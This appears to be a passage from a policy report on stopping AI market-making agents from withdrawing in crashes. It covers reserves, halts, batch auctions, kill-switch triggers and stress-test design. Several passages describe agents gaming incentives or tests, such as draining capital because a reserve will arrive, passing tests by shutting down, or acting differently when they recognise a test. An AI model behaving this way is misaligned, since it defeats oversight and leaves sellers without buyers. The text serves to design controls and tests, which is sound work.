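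Firms must also be willing to use the reserve. Banks can be reluctant to draw on capital buffers if they expect markets or supervisors to punish them. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* sets a goal of replacing several bank buffers with one that regulators can release in stress. A reserve for market makers would need a similar release mechanism that works within seconds.

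An AI agent that knows the reserve exists could learn during training to let its ordinary capital fall close to zero, because extra money always arrives in a crash. The firm should therefore keep the reserve outside the agent's control and release it only for purchases.

### A public buyer of last resort

A central bank can keep buying when private firms have run out of capital, because it creates the money it spends. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of gilts over 13 days in the 2022 crisis, and the Federal Reserve bought far more Treasuries in March 2020. Prices steadied both times. Public authorities buy shares less often, but Hong Kong's bought about HK$118 billion of them in August 1998 to defend the stock market and the currency.

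These interventions suit crises that last for days. The market-wide falls in Paris ended long before any committee could have met. A public body could instead leave standing buy orders in the order book, but it would then buy from every informed seller, and taxpayers would bear the loss.

Private firms may also hold less capital if they expect a rescue. The Bank of Japan spent years buying funds that hold Japanese shares, typically on days when prices had dropped in the morning, so traders came to anticipate it. An AI agent trained on such a history might buy early because it expects the central bank to follow. It could equally learn to wait until the central bank starts buying, which would leave fewer buyers early in the fall. Public buying is best kept for collapses too large for any reasonable private duty to cover, without a published starting price.

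### Trading halts

A halt stops sellers from trading against an empty order book and gives investors time to decide whether the shares are cheap. Trading then usually restarts with an auction, which collects many orders and matches them at one price. During the flash crash of 2010, the Chicago exchange's safeguards paused S&P 500 futures for five seconds. Prices stopped falling and then recovered. One case can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but it shows that a halt needn't be long.

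US exchanges also halt the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020. It would not have helped sellers in the Paris falls, which averaged 2.11%.

Poorly designed halts can speed up selling. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market early twice in four days, and China then abandoned it. In theory, investors who expect a halt sell before trading stops, which brings the halt closer. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, models this "magnet effect" and finds that volatility rises as the price approaches the limit.

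AI agents could strengthen the effect, since they can calculate the chance of a halt continuously and might all decide to sell when prices are about the same distance from triggering one. Halting stocks one by one can also leave traders without reference prices, as happened on August 24, 2015, after 1,278 halts in 471 stocks and funds.

A short halt across a whole group of stocks, followed by an auction in which market makers must bid, would avoid some of these faults. It would also give a firm time to release reserved capital and check whether its agent was working. The EU's 2024 directive makes exchanges disclose why they halted trading and how they set their limits, but it doesn't require anyone to bid when trading resumes.

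### Batch auctions

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held perhaps ten times a second. The exchange would collect all orders from each interval and match them at a single price.

The aim is to protect market makers from losing races to cancel outdated quotes. Suppose a market maker bids €100.00 for 1,000 shares, and a drop in index futures shows that the stock is now worth €99.95. The market maker tries to cancel its bid while four equally fast rivals try to sell to it. A continuous order book processes messages one at a time, so a rival's order is processed first 80% of the time, and the market maker loses €50. With N equally fast firms in the race, including the market maker, it loses with probability (N − 1)/N.

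In a batch auction, the market maker usually has time to cancel before the interval ends. If it doesn't cancel in time, the rivals must compete on price, which pushes the price towards €99.95. Budish and colleagues found that price gaps between S&P 500 futures and a matching fund lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and seven in 2011. The gaps remained about as profitable, which suggests that faster technology had intensified the race without ending it.

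Market makers face this risk most often when the whole market moves, because a change in the index makes their quotes in hundreds of stocks out of date. Batch auctions could therefore remove one reason for them to leave in a market-wide fall. But if auctions ran ten times a second, a fall lasting 9.5 minutes would include 5,700 of them. A firm that bought shares in the first auction would still own them as prices kept falling, and its capital limits would be unchanged.

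Matching orders in batches delays trades slightly and may drive traders to venues that match continuously. Taiwan's stock exchange used batches for years before switching to continuous trading in March 2020. Which AI agents can compete depends on the interval between batches. A tenth of a second is ample for a small neural network but too short for most language models. Longer intervals would let slower and more varied agents bid, but investors would wait longer to trade.

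### Different limits for different firms

Firms with different limits are less likely to leave together. Giving agents varied risk settings was the most effective single change in Kohli's simulation, though those agents were investors rather than market makers. Exchanges could ask each market maker to use a different volatility threshold, a different period for measuring volatility or a different time for checking its losses.

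No firm would volunteer to have the highest threshold, because the last remaining buyer faces the most selling. The exchange could assign it to a different firm each month and pay that firm more. It would also have to keep the thresholds secret, since a trader who knew them could push the price down just far enough to make the next firm leave.

A learned agent may have no written threshold to change. Its limit depends on how its model responds to prices, holdings and time, and two agents with different settings could still withdraw at the same point. Supervisors would have to find that point by running each agent through simulated falls and recording when it withdrew. Different models don't guarantee different behaviour either. Members of a UK advisory group warned in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies could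 cause correlated failures even where firms' models differ.

### Stop controls that remove the buyers

In a speech at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Portugal in late June 2026, Breeden said that the question for regulators now includes "whether the system can also observe and contain" the behaviour of AI agents, FStech reported. She raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that could "limit or stop trading market-wide" if faulty models caused a collapse. AGCC, the chamber of commerce for Aberdeen and Grampian, described this as a call for a kill switch, but FStech reported only that the Bank of England was exploring whether it needed such safeguards. The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) noted that she proposed no specific rules.

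The case for some kind of switch is strong. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. EU rules already require algorithmic trading firms to have a "kill functionality" that can cancel all their unfilled orders at once.

For a market maker, however, cancelling all orders is a withdrawal. If one of five agents malfunctions and its switch stops it, sellers can still trade with the other four firms, but if all five switches respond to the same signal, sellers can't trade with any of them. Suppose each switch wrongly stops a healthy agent in 10% of market-wide falls. All five agents would then stop together in one fall in 100,000 if the errors are independent, but in one fall in ten if the switches use the same signal.

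The choice of signal therefore matters a great deal.

| What triggers the switch | One faulty agent | Healthy agents in a market-wide fall |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's quotes are far from prices on other venues | Stops it | Rarely stops any, because prices fall on every venue |
| The agent sends far more orders than usual | Stops it | May stop several, because all of them update quotes quickly |
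| The agent's losses pass a limit | Stops it, perhaps late | May stop most of them within minutes |
| Market volatility passes a limit | May miss it | Stops all of them |

The first trigger detects a fault in the agent, while the last detects only that the market is moving. A loss limit can be triggered in either case, because a firm can lose money through a fault or by doing its duty. Firms won't give up loss limits, but they could set a separate one for purchases that the duty requires.

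A switch could also stop only some of the agent's activity. It could block the agent's market orders and extra offers, then let a simple program quote in its place, using the exchange's own prices and a spending cap. If five such programs each bid €50,000 for a stock, they would cover about a fifth of the net selling in an average Paris fall. This would prevent trades at absurd prices while staff investigated, but it wouldn't end the fall.

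Switches that stop only AI agents may be more dangerous than a halt for everyone. In a full halt, nobody can sell, so nobody has to sell into a market without bids. If regulators stop only the agents, and the agents had been supplying most of the bids, human investors who want to sell lose most of their buyers. An exchange could prevent this with a rule to halt trading in a stock and hold an auction whenever most of its market makers have been stopped.

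The consortium minutes also record members' concern that fast AI decisions could strain both kill switches and circuit breakers. Some members asked whether a kill switch might disrupt critical functions, such as payments that depended on the system it shut off. These are members' views and not Bank policy, but the question is relevant to market makers because quoting is their critical function.

### The Bank of England's work on herding

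In March 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee noted that firms deciding whether to use AI agents might ignore harm to others, such as making markets more prone to sharp moves. The committee said that extra guardrails might therefore be warranted.

Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what happened. Breeden (2026) rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Her letter said the Bank's tests would focus on "herding" that could amplify selling under stress, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

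Those tests take place in a simulated market. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) announced the work in June as a collaboration between the Bank for International Settlements (which serves central banks), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The researchers will compare language-model portfolio managers with managers that follow fixed rules, to find out what makes the agents' decisions more or less correlated. A project summary, BIS's *Project Logos*, adds that they will examine amplification under stress and look for ways to influence the agents' behaviour. According to Now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026), the possible responses under study include circuit breakers and kill switches.

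The project as announced simulates portfolio managers, who have no duty to quote, so it can't show whether obligated agents would leave the market. Adding market makers to the simulation would let the central banks test this. They could also test stop controls by switching off the agents halfway through a fall and measuring what happened to the remaining sellers.

The Bank regards this as preparation for a future problem. According to the July *Financial Stability Report*, trading firms find it hard to predict what autonomous systems will do and to set limits on them, but may begin to rely on them more directly if the systems start to outperform older models in tests. The report asks whether regulators have the "visibility, indicators, and intervention mechanisms" to contain what the agents do together.

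By November, the committee had grown more concerned about control. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that recent incidents showed how hard it is to align and control both individual agents and groups of them. Business Quarter reported that the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, but wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. It also warned that harm could occur even if every agent did what its designers intended. An agent that uses its permitted time away from the market during a crash could cause this kind of harm, and a switch that looks for faults would not stop it.

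Business Quarter reported that in a survey the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 46% of responding firms had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered financial services in general, so few of the agents are likely to be making markets.

### Testing an agent before approval

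EU rules require firms to test a trading algorithm before using it. To pass, the algorithm must work effectively in stressed conditions and allow the firm to switch it off where necessary. An agent could pass by shutting down cleanly in a crash, so a test for an obligated market maker should instead measure whether it keeps buying.

The simplest useful test compares how an agent trades one stock in two falls. In the first, the stock drops by 2% in ten minutes while the others stay steady. In the second, its price follows the same path and the same orders arrive, but 13 other stocks fall too. Any difference in the agent's trading of that stock is then a response to the wider fall. The table shows invented results for an agent that should fail the test.

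| Measured in the same stock | It falls alone | It falls with 13 others |
|---|---|---|
| Time with a bid in the book | 100% | 100% |
| Average size of bids within 0.5% of the best price | €50,000 | €4,000 |
| Net purchases | €180,000 | −€60,000 |

This agent would pass a test that measured only its presence, but the other two measures show that it withdraws and sells when the whole market falls.

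The testers should repeat the pair with different starting conditions, such as an agent that already owns too many shares, is low on capital or still has most of its permitted absence left. They should also leave the firm's loss limits, fallback program and kill switch running, because any of these could remove the quotes even if the agent would have kept quoting.

An agent that keeps trading alongside other market makers may still withdraw if some of them do. In a market with five market makers, a full test of one agent would cover all 16 combinations of the other four being present or absent. Testing should also put the firms' actual agents in one simulated market, since agents that pass separately could still fail together. Firms would be reluctant to show their models to competitors, so the exchange or a regulator would have to run this joint test.

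*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) provides an open-source market that could be a starting point for tests. Language models trade in it through a persistent order book with market orders, limit orders and partial fills. Testers would have to add many related stocks, quoting duties and capital limits. The consortium's members also suggested wargaming, which could include the people who decide whether to override an agent.

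If an AI agent keeps buying in all of 59 independent test falls, testers can be 95% confident that it would leave in fewer than 5% of similar falls. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 falls without a failure. Variations on the crash of 2020 are not independent, so 299 of them would be closer to one test than to 299. The sample should include falls with different causes and speeds, and some should continue without a rebound so that an agent can't pass just by betting on a recovery.

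An agent may also behave differently if it recognises the test. Now Finance reported that Breeden compared AI models to teenagers who behave differently when someone is watching. Testers could hide the simulated falls among weeks of ordinary trading and change company names and dates. They could also run the agent on live prices without sending its orders, though this wouldn't show how the market would respond to those orders.

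In 2024, Hall stressed the need for rigorous testing of "deep trading agents" and warned that heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. Approval should also expire when the agent changes. Members of the Bank's consortium noted that outside vendors often update their models at short notice, so the agent quoting in a crash may not be the one the exchange tested. The exchange could require firms to freeze the approved version and repeat the tests with paired falls before switching to a new one.
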